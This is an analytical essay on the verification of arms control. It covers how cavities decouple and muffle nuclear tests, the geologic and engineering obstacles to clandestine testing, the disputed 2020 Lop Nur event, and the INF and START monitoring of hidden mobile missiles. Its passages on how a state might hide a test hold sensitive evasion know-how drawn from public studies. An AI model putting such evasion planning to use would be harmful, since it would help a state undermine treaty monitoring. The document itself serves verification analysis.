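On 22 October 1964, the United States fired Salmon, a tamped 5.3-kiloton explosion about 830 metres down in a Mississippi salt dome. The explosion left a stable cavity about 17 metres in radius. On 3 December 1966, the United States fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton explosion, in that cavity. Sterling's signal was about 72 times smaller than a tamped explosion of the same yield would have produced. A calculation shortly before the test had predicted a reduction by a factor of 125.

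Experts disagree on whether a cavity in salt can achieve a decoupling factor above 70. Sterling exceeded Latter's pressure limit by a factor of 1.8, so a larger cavity might have done better, and Murphy and Barker cite simulations that give factors of 100 to 200 in much larger ones. The National Research Council instead relies on a 1990 re-examination of the records, which found that Sterling was nearly fully decoupled and that more space would not have raised the factor above about 70. The measured figure deserves more weight, since similar simulations have often predicted more decoupling than the tests produced. But a mismatch can also come from errors in analyzing the test data. The first report on Sterling found less high-frequency energy than the theory predicted, and *Sterling revisited* (1987) traced the difference to noise that the original analysts had not handled properly.

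The Soviet Union carried out the largest test of this effect in a salt dome at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. On 22 December 1971, a tamped explosion of 64 kilotons opened a cavity with an average diameter of 74 metres. On 29 March 1976, the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons inside it. The magnitudes were 6.06 and 4.06, so the first signal had 100 times the amplitude of the second. If the signal is proportional to the yield, the larger yield of the first explosion explains a factor of 6.4 to 8, and the cavity explains the remaining factor of roughly 12 to 16. The National Research Council puts the cavity's effect at 12 to 15.

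The Azgir cavity had room for about 3 kilotons under the Geneva specification, so the explosion overloaded it about threefold. That was far less overloading than at Cowboy, but the factor by which the cavity reduced the seismic signal was still only about a fifth of Sterling's. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling had predicted a factor of 50 to 65. Seismic stations across Europe and Asia and as far away as Canada recorded the explosion. Azgir is therefore strong evidence against Latter's claim about 20 kilotons in a small cavity. It was a nuclear explosion of the relevant size, while Cowboy's largest charge was less than a ton.

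A different cavity at Azgir shows that muffling depends on the air in a cavity as well as the space. A 27-kiloton explosion in 1968 left a hole of 101,000 cubic metres, which filled with water. Between 1975 and 1979, Soviet scientists fired six nuclear devices in it, none larger than 0.5 kilotons. If the cavity had held air, all six would have been fully decoupled and distant stations would have missed them. Because water carries a shock far better than air, distant stations recorded the two largest at magnitudes between 4.0 and 4.5.

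American scientists also looked for partial decoupling in much smaller cavities, which would be cheaper for a cheater to dig. In the Misty Echo test, they exploded a device in a hemispherical chamber of 11 metres radius and compared it with Mineral Quarry, a nearby tamped test. Surface measurements were inconclusive because the waves from the two explosions had passed through different ground on the way up. Garbin, in *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events*, therefore used instruments buried within 400 metres of each explosion and scaled the Mineral Quarry signal to Misty Echo's yield. He found that the chamber had roughly doubled the signal, so there was no decoupling.

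This result is consistent with Cowboy, because the Misty Echo chamber was far smaller for its yield. Its radius, scaled to 1 kiloton, was a little over 2 metres, compared with 25.6 metres under the Geneva specification. A cheater can save some digging by accepting a partly decoupled test, but below some size a cavity muffles nothing, and the experiments do not establish that size precisely.

### Why there is no single factor

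The decoupling factor falls at high frequencies. A tamped explosion sends out seismic waves from a large damaged zone, and a large source radiates high frequencies less well than low ones. A decoupled explosion acts on a much smaller region, the cavity wall, so its signal starts to weaken at a higher frequency. For a 10-kiloton explosion in salt, the tamped signal begins to weaken above about 2 hertz (cycles per second) and the decoupled one above about 12.5. The National Research Council puts the factor at about 70 at low frequencies but only 15 at about 10 hertz. For 1 kiloton, it is about 30 at 15 hertz and 10 at 25 hertz.

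The pressure in the cavity also adds high frequencies to the signal, because the shock bounces back and forth and causes short spikes in pressure at the wall before the pressure settles to a steady level. Larson (1979), in *Spherical Wave Propagation in Elastic Media and Its Application to Energy Coupling*, modelled a first spike nearly 20 times as high as the steady pressure. The spike barely changed the low-frequency signal but greatly strengthened the high-frequency signal.

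The location of the seismometers therefore affects how well a cavity hides a test. The 1959 panel expected stations more than 2,000 kilometres away to record mostly frequencies below 1 hertz, at which decoupling works best. Modern stations closer to the source often record signals up to 20 hertz in most of Russia and in North Korea, where the rock carries such waves well. Experimenters can also misjudge a cavity's effect by comparing signals of different frequencies. In Kirghizia, the largest ground movement from a tamped 1-ton charge was only about ten times that from the same charge in a cavity, but the two peaks had different frequencies. Comparing the signals at the same low frequency gave the factor of 25.

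The factor also depends on the rock around the tamped explosion. Latter's factor of 300 compared a cavity in salt with a tamped explosion in tuff, while Cowboy's factor of 120 used salt for both. Latter saw no conflict between the two figures because a tamped explosion in tuff seemed to produce a signal two or three times stronger than one in salt. Dividing 300 by 2.5 gives 120. Anyone quoting a factor should name both rocks, because a cheater could otherwise count the benefit of changing rock twice.

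In Larson's elastic theory, an explosion in a granite cavity would send out a signal about a third as strong as the same explosion in a salt cavity, because granite is stiffer. Yet tests in hard rock with chemical explosives, using charges from a few pounds to about 10 tons, have given decoupling factors of only about 20 to 40. Real rock has joints and faults that the theory leaves out, and chemical explosives may decouple less well than nuclear ones, so these tests do not settle how well a granite cavity would muffle a nuclear explosion.

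Layers in the Earth's crust may also affect how well a cavity muffles an explosion. In *A Comparison of Standard Evasion Scenarios at Near Regional Distances*, Bos, App and colleagues (1997) simulated 1-kiloton explosions 300 metres down in granite and followed the waves for 100 and 200 kilometres. Earlier calculations for uniform rock had given reductions by factors of 20 to 100. With five layers included, a spherical cavity with a radius of 32 metres reduced the waves only threefold, as did a chamber full of rubble. A flat mine room with the same radius and a height of 3 metres reduced them fivefold. Bos and colleagues attributed the smaller reductions mainly to the layers, which bend and reflect the waves and spread their energy over different parts of the signal.

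The simulated factors of 3 to 5 would make decoupling nearly worthless, but they should not replace the measured ones. The simulation left out the absorption of waves by rock, could not represent frequencies above 3 or 4 hertz, and produced some artificial ringing. Waves from the 1976 Azgir explosion crossed hundreds of kilometres of real, layered Earth and still showed a factor of 12 to 15, even though the cavity was too small for full decoupling. The simulation is better evidence that a factor measured near an explosion may not hold at a station 100 kilometres away than it is for the low factors themselves.

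### What nobody has tested

Sterling, at 0.38 kilotons, is the largest nuclear explosion known to have been almost fully decoupled, so the factor of 70 for a test of 1 to 10 kilotons is an extrapolation. The National Research Council knew of no decoupled nuclear test in a salt cavity made by mining or by dissolving the salt. Both Sterling and the 1976 Azgir test used cavities that earlier nuclear explosions had opened, and the salt around such a cavity may behave differently from salt that has not been shocked by a nuclear explosion. Nobody is known to have fully decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock, although a state without thick salt deposits, such as North Korea, would have to do so to hide a test this way. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have tried decoupling nuclear explosions.

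Because of this uncertainty, the National Research Council suggests that the two sides plan for different reductions in the seismic signal. In hard rock, the monitoring side should allow for a reduction by a factor of up to 40, while a cautious cheater should count on no more than 10 to 20. For a 1-kiloton test, the monitor would then plan for a signal equivalent to a 25-ton tamped explosion, and the cheater for one equivalent to 50 to 100 tons. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that the main international seismic network, once complete, would detect tamped explosions of 30 to 60 tons in hard rock across most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa. The monitor would therefore have to plan for missing the test, and the cheater for being detected.

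## From a physical possibility to a workable secret test

To hide a nuclear test in a cavity that muffles the explosion, a cheater has to find suitable rock, dig out a space the size of a large building, trap the radioactive gas and keep everyone involved silent. In 1959, American physicists worked out the theory of how such a cavity muffles an explosion, but analysts examined these practical tasks one by one only after the theory had disrupted a set of negotiations.

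### The Geneva network and the talks of 1958 to 1963

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the West and the Soviet bloc met in Geneva to design a network to monitor a nuclear test ban. They proposed about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, which they expected to detect and identify most underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. Each year the posts would also record 20 to 100 earthquakes of similar strength that analysts could not distinguish from explosions, and inspectors would visit some of those sites.

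The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty that October. American scientists soon found two faults in the network. New data from tests in Nevada suggested that explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so more earthquakes would be mistaken for 5-kiloton tests. The cavity was a worse problem, because in theory it could hide a far larger explosion from the same posts. Inspections could not solve this, because inspectors go where seismometers have recorded something suspicious, and the seismometers might record nothing suspicious from a well-muffled test. Hans Bethe presented the cavity theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva in November 1959. The next year he wrote in *The Atlantic* that doing so had embarrassed him, because it implied that Americans thought the Russians capable of cheating on a massive scale.

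In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, then thought to correspond to about 20 kilotons. The talks soon broke down over other disputes, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Nikita Khrushchev revived the idea of a complete ban in December 1962 by offering two or three inspections a year. The Americans reduced their demand from about 20 inspections to seven, but no further. Khrushchev believed that American officials had already told his side three would be enough, and he refused to accept more. The treaty of August 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the country.

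If the network had recorded 100 unexplained events a year, seven inspections would have covered 7 per cent of them and three inspections 3 per cent. Good seismologists could have picked the most suspicious events to inspect, but neither number of inspections would have helped find a decoupled test too weak for the network to record.

### Where a country could dig

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, examined the practical obstacles to a secret nuclear test in 1988, and the National Academies did so in 2002 and 2012. The 2012 report, by the National Research Council, listed nine groups of questions. To hide a test of 1 to 5 kilotons with high confidence, a state would need a good answer to every question that applied to its plan.

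In *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, written for the US Geological Survey, Leith (2001) compared the geologic options for a secret test and found thick salt the best. Companies hollow out salt by solution mining, in which they pump water down a pipe to dissolve the salt and then pump out the brine. At the rates the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve paid in 1992, dissolving enough salt for a 1-kiloton test would cost about $118,000, and for a 10-kiloton test about $1.2 million. A typical cavern in that reserve has three times the volume needed for a 10-kiloton test.

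Getting the water and disposing of the brine are harder than finding the money. Each cubic metre of cavity takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water, so a cavity for a 1-kiloton test needs some 460,000 cubic metres of water and produces a similar amount of brine. The National Research Council considered this a major problem in the dry parts of Iran, Pakistan, India and north-western China.

The cheater must then empty the cavity, because a brine-filled one would not muffle the explosion. The National Research Council warned that operators rarely empty very large cavities, which may collapse. Leith described two German caverns that held up well during five months at atmospheric pressure while their operators drained them, and one in Alabama that had no roof falls in more than six months without internal pressure. Another German cavern lost 11 per cent of its volume when its roof fell in.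 These cases suggest that a cavity could stay open long enough for a test. But the top of the Alabama cavern is only 457 metres down, and the best depth for a decoupled test is about 900 metres, where salt creeps inward more readily.

Many countries also lack salt where a secret tester would need it. Leith found none in North Korea and very little in India, Israel or Libya. China, Iran, Iraq and Russia have plenty, but according to the National Research Council there is no thick salt at the established Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites. Soviet explosions left eight cavities in salt that could fully decouple a kiloton or more, but Russia no longer has any of them because they are all in what is now Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan.

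Hard rock is available almost everywhere, but it costs at least ten times as much to excavate. Estimates from 1994 ranged from $2.4 million for a spherical cavity for a 1-kiloton test to $30 million for a 10-kiloton one. A country that had to import the drilling machines would also leave purchase records. Leith considered a 1-kiloton cavity a common project and a 10-kiloton one rare but feasible, especially if the builders dug a long room instead of a sphere. He assumed 1 kiloton needs a radius of 20 metres. The National Research Council preferred 25 metres, which nearly doubles the volume, so the difficulties Leith expected at 1 kiloton would begin at about half a kiloton.

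The cheater also has to hide the excavated rock from satellites or pass it off as ordinary mining waste. Digging even Leith's smaller cavity produces 33,500 cubic metres of granite, which weighs roughly 90,000 tonnes and would fill a 20-tonne lorry 4,500 times.

Leith's examples show that engineers have dug very wide cavities and very deep ones, but a cheater needs one that is both wide and deep, and must dig it in secret. Norwegians built an underground ice-hockey hall 61 metres wide for the 1994 Olympics, but it is only 25 to 50 metres down, too shallow to contain a nuclear test of any size. Canadians dug a physics laboratory more than 2 kilometres down, but it is only 22 metres wide and took 30 months. Neither project was secret.

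### Gas, yield and witnesses

A nuclear explosion produces radioactive gases such as xenon, which barely react with rock and can seep to the surface through cracks. Leith compiled records of earlier tests. At the main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan, about half of 345 underground tests released no gas, nearly as many leaked slowly, and fewer than 4 per cent vented (released gas in a rush). The French buried their Pacific tests deeper and found no sign of leakage from 121 of 140.

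The Soviet figures overstate the risk for a careful cheater, because Soviet teams tolerated slow leaks. A cheater could dig deeper, test the cavity with small chemical explosions and tracer gas, and wait for favourable weather. But nearly all of this experience comes from tamped tests. The National Research Council points out that a decoupled explosion does not melt the surrounding rock, so it considers leaks through cracks in hard rock far more likely. Salt seals itself better than hard rock. After Sterling, the American test in a salt cavity, monitors found only a little gas, which had leaked along the firing cable.

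The cheater must also predict the yield, although finding out the yield is often the reason for a test. Suppose a cavity is exactly the right size for the planned 1-kiloton explosion, but the device produces 3 kilotons. The overloaded cavity at Azgir muffled its explosion by a factor of 12 to 15. If this one does no better, the signal matches a tamped explosion of 200 to 250 tons. The planned test would have looked like about 14 tons, so a threefold error in yield makes the signal at least 14 times stronger.

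One such error occurred in 1957, when an American safety experiment unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada site, according to Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

Radar satellites can measure small movements of the ground, so the land above a new cavity must not sink noticeably during the digging or after the test. Cables, drill rigs and instruments must be few and well hidden, and the cheater must clear them away before inspectors can arrive. Everyone who digs, measures or reads the results must keep the secret. The National Research Council adds that a region with a civil war or a hostile ethnic group would be a poor place for a secret test.

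A working mine offers an excuse for digging and noise. But mines split large blasts into many small charges fired in sequence, which cuts the seismic signal by a factor of 30 to 100, so a nuclear explosion going off all at once stands out. One study put the limit for a hidden explosion at 10 per cent of the mine's blast. The National Research Council calculates that, at this limit, a mine could hide a tamped test of only 20 to 60 tons, even with the largest routine blasts recorded by the international network. Seismologists can also compare a new signal from a busy mine with hundreds of old ones.

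### How large a test could a country hide?

The studies agree about large explosions and disagree most about the range from 1 to 10 kilotons.

| Study | Below about 1 kiloton | 1 to 10 kilotons | Above 10 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | Possible in salt, granite and some other rocks | Uncertain | No credible method |
| Leith, 2001 | Possible in most countries with care | Possible in salt; in hard rock, only with great effort | Possible to dig in salt, but probably detected in much of Eurasia |
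| National Research Council, 2012 | Up to half a kiloton in hard rock | Not credible for the countries that worry the United States | Impractical |

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody could be confident of hiding a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. Part of the later disagreement comes from better seismometers, which by 2012 recorded much smaller events across Asia. The rest comes from differences in what the researchers asked. Leith asked mainly whether geology and engineering rule out a suitable cavity, and found that they usually do not. The National Research Council asked whether a particular state with little or no experience of decoupling could complete every task in secret.

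A state could still benefit from a hidden test of a few hundred tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports the Academies' view that explosions below 100 tons help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a state could improve some warhead designs and check compact ones. China has conducted 45 known tests and the United States more than a thousand, so China has more to learn from such experiments.

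### Multiplying the steps

A long list of tasks invites an analyst to multiply. The probabilities below are invented.

| Task | Chance of success | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Find a large body of sound rock | 0.9 | Once |
| Dig and dispose of the rubble unnoticed | 0.8 | Once |
| Keep everyone silent | 0.8 | Once |
| Keep the yield within the cavity's limit | 0.9 | Every test |
| Contain the gas | 0.8 | Every test |
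| Keep the seismic signal from giving the test away | 0.8 | Every test |

Each of the six tasks has at least an 80 per cent chance of success, but if they are independent, the chance of completing one secret test is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. A new weapon usually needs more than one test. The three tasks that recur with each test have a joint chance of 0.576, as do the three that are done only once, so a programme of three tests in the same cavity has a 0.576<sup>4</sup>, or 11 per cent, chance of success.

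The chance of success depends heavily on whether the six possible failures are independent. Their probabilities in a single test add up to exactly 1.0, so if no two failures ever happen together, one of them is certain to happen and the chance of success is zero. If the failures all tend to occur in the same incompetent programmes, the chance of success can be as high as 0.8.

Success at one task can make success at another more or less likely. A deeper cavity holds gas better and may also be in tighter rock. A remote site has fewer witnesses, but lorries and drill rigs are more conspicuous there. An analyst can also lower the product of the task probabilities simply by dividing the work more finely. If "dig unnoticed" has a probability of 0.8 as a single task, splitting it into four tasks at 0.9 each reduces that to 0.66.

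Failure at a task doesn't always mean exposure. A state that drills into cracked rock can try another hill, and one whose trial cavity leaks tracer gas can give up before committing a violation. In the example, a programme that reaches the firing stage has already passed the early tasks, so its chance of hiding one test is 58 per cent, up from 33 per cent at the start. The monitoring side should consider both figures. The lower one matters for deterrence because it is the chance of success a government faces when deciding whether to start. The higher one applies once a government has dug its cavity without being noticed.

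### The case that the threat was real

People who took decoupling seriously could agree that the tasks were difficult but reply that nuclear weapons programmes routinely do difficult things in secret. Leith thought the costs were small compared with those of developing a weapon. He concluded that monitoring limited a cheater more than geology or engineering did.

Seismic monitoring was particularly weak at identifying explosions. Leith estimated that seismologists need a signal about half a magnitude unit stronger to identify an event as an explosion than to detect it. In July 2000, a standard analysis classified a 100-ton chemical explosion of magnitude 4.0 as an earthquake. Iran, Iraq and parts of China have salt deposits in regions with frequent earthquakes, where a cheater could plausibly deny that a small signal was a test.

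The US Senate discussed these worries in October 1999, when it debated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a ban on all nuclear explosions that the United States had signed in 1996. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had backed earlier arms treaties, argued that modern mining techniques and natural rock formations let countries muffle tests so that the network could not detect them. Other opponents wanted the United States to stay free to test its ageing warheads. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

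Believers in the threat also cited two Soviet explosions in mines, in 1972 and 1979, as successful evasions. The National Research Council answers that neither was decoupled and that seismometers recorded both. The 1972 explosion is a poor example of evasion, since 47 stations picked it up. The reply is weaker for the 1979 explosion, of about 300 tons in a Ukrainian coal mine. *The New York Times* reported its date and place in 1992, and seismologists published their analysis of the signal in 1993. Because nobody recognised the recording for 13 years, it would not have given timely warning of a violation.

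The sceptics have the stronger argument about explosions of several kilotons, because the only test of that size in a cavity was clearly detectable from abroad. Lugar's concern was much better founded for explosions of a few hundred tons, and in 2026 the United States accused China of preparing for secret tests of that size.

### The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons (*Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, 2026). He said China had used decoupling to hide the tests and had conducted one on 22 June 2020. China has signed the test ban treaty but, like the United States, has not ratified it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United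 States to resume its own tests.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from that area. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The Associated Press article *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he later told the Conference on Disarmament that the signal looked like a single explosion, unlike typical mine blasts.

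The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, was more cautious. It confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart, at estimated positions about 60 kilometres from each other (CTBTO 2026). The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found strong compression waves and weak shear waves, which fits an explosion. But small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

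Two other checks found no clear evidence of a nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite photographs of Lop Nur's northern tunnels taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They called the result inconclusive because the site is large and a test in an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of seismic data for signals resembling known events. He found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June, and attributed most to mining and other industry because of their timing. He did not identify any as a nuclear test.

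By the formulas that the National Research Council uses for small explosions, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a tamped explosion of roughly 20 to 50 tons, depending on the region's geology. If a cavity in hard rock had weakened the signal by a factor of 10 to 40, the yield could have been from 200 tons to 2 kilotons. That range includes the yields DiNanno mentioned, but a small earthquake or an ordinary chemical blast could produce the same magnitude. The hard-rock factors are the right ones to use for Lop Nur because the National Research Council reports no thick salt there, and China's earlier underground tests were in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez had thought the site suited to decoupling because of its salt lake.

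### What weak evidence can show

A well-hidden test should leave weak evidence, so weak evidence does not refute the American claim. It supports the claim only if it would have been less likely without a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful cheater's test visibly changes the site one time in five, and that routine work alone does so one time in twenty. The probability that photographs show no change is then 0.8 if there was a test and 0.95 if there was not. Photographs that show no change therefore lower the odds of a test by only about a sixth.

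How strongly the seismic signal points to a test depends on how the United States chose the date. Suppose explosion-like signals of this size come from the area on one day in 50, and a decoupled test would produce such a signal half the time. If an informant had named 22 June in advance, a signal on that day would be 25 times as likely with a test as without one (0.5 ÷ 0.02). If analysts had instead searched a year of recordings, they would have expected about seven such signals even if China had tested nothing, so finding one would be almost no evidence of a test.

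DiNanno did not explain how the United States determined the date. He described the Chinese army's motives and planned yields, which no seismometer can measure, so Washington presumably had other intelligence. He gave no evidence for those statements, and by 17 February no other government had confirmed the allegation, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). The public evidence is compatible with a hidden test but does not establish one.

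Better measurements could narrow the uncertainty. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test in a tunnel. It may show what signals to expect from such a test, but it cannot reveal what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only once it enters into force, and nine more states must ratify it first. Seismometers closer to the site would help sooner. Yeaw said that China had refused in talks to allow them as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its Nevada site.

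## Hidden mobile missiles and the design of the INF Treaty and START

A state that hides missiles has to keep them hidden and working for years, whereas a nuclear test is over in a moment. In the 1980s, American planners worried that the Soviet Union would build more mobile missiles than it declared, hide the surplus, and bring it out in a crisis. Mobile missiles travel on trucks or trains, so they need no fixed launch site that would reveal them.

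The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) describes two versions of this scenario. In one, the extra missiles and launchers stay in storage until the Soviet Union openly abandons the treaty. Rail-mobile missiles would suit this version best, because the Soviet Union could hitch extra launcher cars to trains that already had crews and support cars. In the other version, called "hot bunking", illegal launchers take turns with legal ones at the same bases, so satellite images would never show more than the permitted number there.

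### Why satellites could count silos but not trucks

The treaties of the 1970s limited launchers, not the missiles themselves. This worked while long-range land missiles needed silos, which satellites can photograph and count. A mobile missile comes in a sealed canister and needs far simpler launch equipment, so a missile in a warehouse may be nearly as useful as one on a base. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the START Treaty* (1992) found that American intelligence could count deployed silo missiles with "virtual certainty" but that its ability to monitor stored mobile missiles was "questionable".

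American intelligence agencies had already tried to estimate how large a hidden force could be. Their paper, which Gates sent to the White House (*Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates*), analyzed a hypothetical ban on all ballistic missiles by 1996. It ranked ways of cheating in the years before the ban by how well the United States could monitor them. Stockpiling extra mobile missiles and launchers was the hardest to monitor, and testing new weapons was the easiest. The agencies suggested planning for a hidden force of 100 to 200 road-mobile launchers or about 50 rail-mobile ones. They had low or very low confidence of finding missiles stored at undeclared sites, even with fairly comprehensive inspections.

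*Verifying START*, a 1990 article in *Arms Control Today*, argued the opposite, that even a few hundred illegal mobile warheads would need so many command posts, repair shops and test facilities that the United States would surely detect them. The two assessments differ partly over what counts as detection. The agencies thought they might well notice some activity connected with 100 to 200 hidden launchers, but doubted that they could show it was an illegal deployment, especially if the force was dispersed and only partly ready. They had already spent years trying to find out whether about 50 SS-16 missiles were at Plesetsk, a major test range that they watched closely, and never settled the question. The agencies' assessment is therefore more convincing, although they admitted that their numbers were rough.

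### A ban instead of a ceiling

The SS-20 was a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. In 1981, according to NTI's history of the negotiations, President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles, while the Soviet Union proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft for each side. Under a ceiling, an American who saw an SS-20 would have needed to know how many others existed to tell whether it was illegal. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the missiles, so a single SS-20 anywhere after the deadline for eliminating them was a violation. A ban also closes the legal bases, workshops and training grounds that could support hidden missiles of the same type.

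Reason's *Trust But Verify* criticized the ban on SS-20s, arguing that the United States did not know how many existed and had outlawed them all to avoid having to count them. Avoiding the count is indeed an advantage of a ban. A ban also makes a hidden missile harder to use, because the owner can no longer explain away a flight test, a training exercise or a convoy, but it does not locate a missile that is already in a warehouse.

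The treaty then closed particular routes:

- Each side declared its missiles and where it kept them, and inspectors made baseline visits to check the numbers. A false figure for a declared base therefore risked early exposure.
- Inspectors watched the destruction of the missiles, so neither side could report a missile destroyed and keep it.
- For 13 years, inspectors could visit declared and former missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year at the end. They named the site after arriving in the country. The host had to stop missile-sized objects from leaving within an hour and deliver the inspectors within nine hours. This made it risky to move hidden missiles back into their old bases.

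None of these rules let inspectors search an undeclared warehouse. Nitze explained that only inspections anywhere and at any time could offer hope of finding every missile, and that the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on its territory. The treaty relied instead on his argument that a hidden force would decay. The intelligence agencies agreed, but added that a state could slow the decay by testing similar rockets as space launchers.

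### Watching the factory gate

The Soviet Union assembled the SS-20 at a factory in Votkinsk that also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile the INF Treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, and an SS-20 was small enough to fit in an SS-25's canister. The factory could therefore have kept making SS-20s and shipped them as SS-25s.

To close this route, the treaty let American inspectors live at Votkinsk and watch the gate day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021). But when the Senate was about to vote, the two governments still had not agreed on what the Americans could examine. In May 1988, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee recommended a delay because of a dispute over on-site inspection (Los Angeles Times, *INF Treaty in Trouble*). The *Report of the Select Committee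 on Intelligence* (1989) describes how senators and officials then drafted the American negotiating statement together. The result confirmed that inspectors could examine SS-25s leaving the factory.

Inspectors could require the factory to open up to eight canisters a year. If the factory shipped 80 canisters in a year and five held SS-20s, opening eight at random would catch at least one SS-20 only 42 per cent of the time. From 1990, the Americans could also use an X-ray machine at the gate to check missiles without opening the canisters.

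Votkinsk is the best-known example of monitoring a chokepoint, a step that a cheater must take and cannot easily duplicate in secret. A state can hide missiles in thousands of buildings but can assemble them in very few. An inspector who counts everything leaving the assembly plant can therefore limit the size of the hidden stock without searching the warehouses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that intelligence agencies estimate a factory built between 500 and 600 missiles before monitoring began. Over the next five years, inspectors count another 100 leaving the factory. The state fires 60 in tests that the other side observes, destroys 40 in front of inspectors, and declares that it has 500 left.

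| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Built before monitoring | 500 | 600 |
| Counted at the gate | 100 | 100 |
| Fired, destroyed or declared | −600 | −600 |
| Possible hidden stock | 0 | 100 |

The hidden stock cannot exceed 100 missiles. All of the uncertainty comes from the years before monitoring. The gate count cannot reduce that uncertainty, but it prevents it from growing. If analysts had known only that the factory made between 10 and 30 missiles a year, the upper limit would have kept rising by 10 a year, reaching 150 after five years.

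The limit also holds only if there is no second factory. A secret plant making 10 missiles a year would add 50 to the hidden stock in five years, none of which would pass the gate. So the best chokepoint is the step hardest to repeat elsewhere, which may come earlier than final assembly.

### How many SS-20s existed?

The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s, 405 deployed and 245 in storage. American agencies disagreed about whether to believe the declaration. A February 1988 article in the *New York City Tribune*, kept in the CIA's file on the treaty, cited unnamed officials for these estimates.

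| Source of estimate | SS-20s | Compared with the declared 650 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 | 50–100 fewer |
| CIA and State Department, revised | 700 | 50 more |
| Draft joint estimate of the intelligence agencies, 1988 | 950 | 300 more |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000–1,200 | 350–550 more |

The estimates varied so widely because satellites could count launchers in the field but not spare missiles. According to the same article, the Pentagon had always reported at least one spare missile for each launcher. With about 400 launchers, raising the assumed number of Soviet spares per launcher from one to two raises the estimated total from about 800 missiles to about 1,200.

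The dispute became political because 300 hidden SS-20s could carry 900 warheads. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, accused the Soviet Union of concealing between 165 and 300 of the missiles. The *Tribune* reported that Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower its estimate, and that the agency head had refused because there was no new evidence. Carlucci publicly answered Helms with Nitze's argument about decay.

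The CIA's agreement with the declaration was weak evidence that the declaration was true. The agency's first estimate had been lower than the number of missiles the Soviet Union declared, and it raised the estimate only afterwards. The paper that Gates sent to the White House had given a range of about 175 to 525 undeployed SS-20s. The declared figure of 245 fits within that range, but so would a figure twice as high.

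The treaty came into force on 1 June 1988, and Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records that both sides had destroyed all their declared missiles by 1 June 1991. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s, according to the history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American inspections. The destruction confirmed that the declared missiles existed but could not show that there were no others. No hidden SS-20 force has been found since, which counts against the highest estimates.

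### Limits on missiles that remained legal

START, which the two countries signed in July 1991, was harder to monitor because it allowed each country mobile long-range missiles carrying up to 1,100 warheads in total. An American satellite photograph of an SS-25 on a truck showed a violation only if that missile was surplus or in the wrong place. START's rules for mobile missiles were meant to make a surplus missile look different from a legal one.

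Every mobile missile had a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner reported and inspectors could read. Under hot bunking, an illegal missile at a base would have had either an unlisted number or a copy of another missile's number. The cheater would have had to forge numbers and make sure that inspectors never saw the same number twice.

Launchers on trucks had to be based in restricted areas of no more than 5 square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Each area could have only enough garages for the launchers declared there. During routine training, launchers had to stay within a larger deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, so a missile seen outside it without notice was evidence of a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment would have liked a notice each time a launcher left its base, but expected the treaty to require one only when missiles left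 the deployment area.

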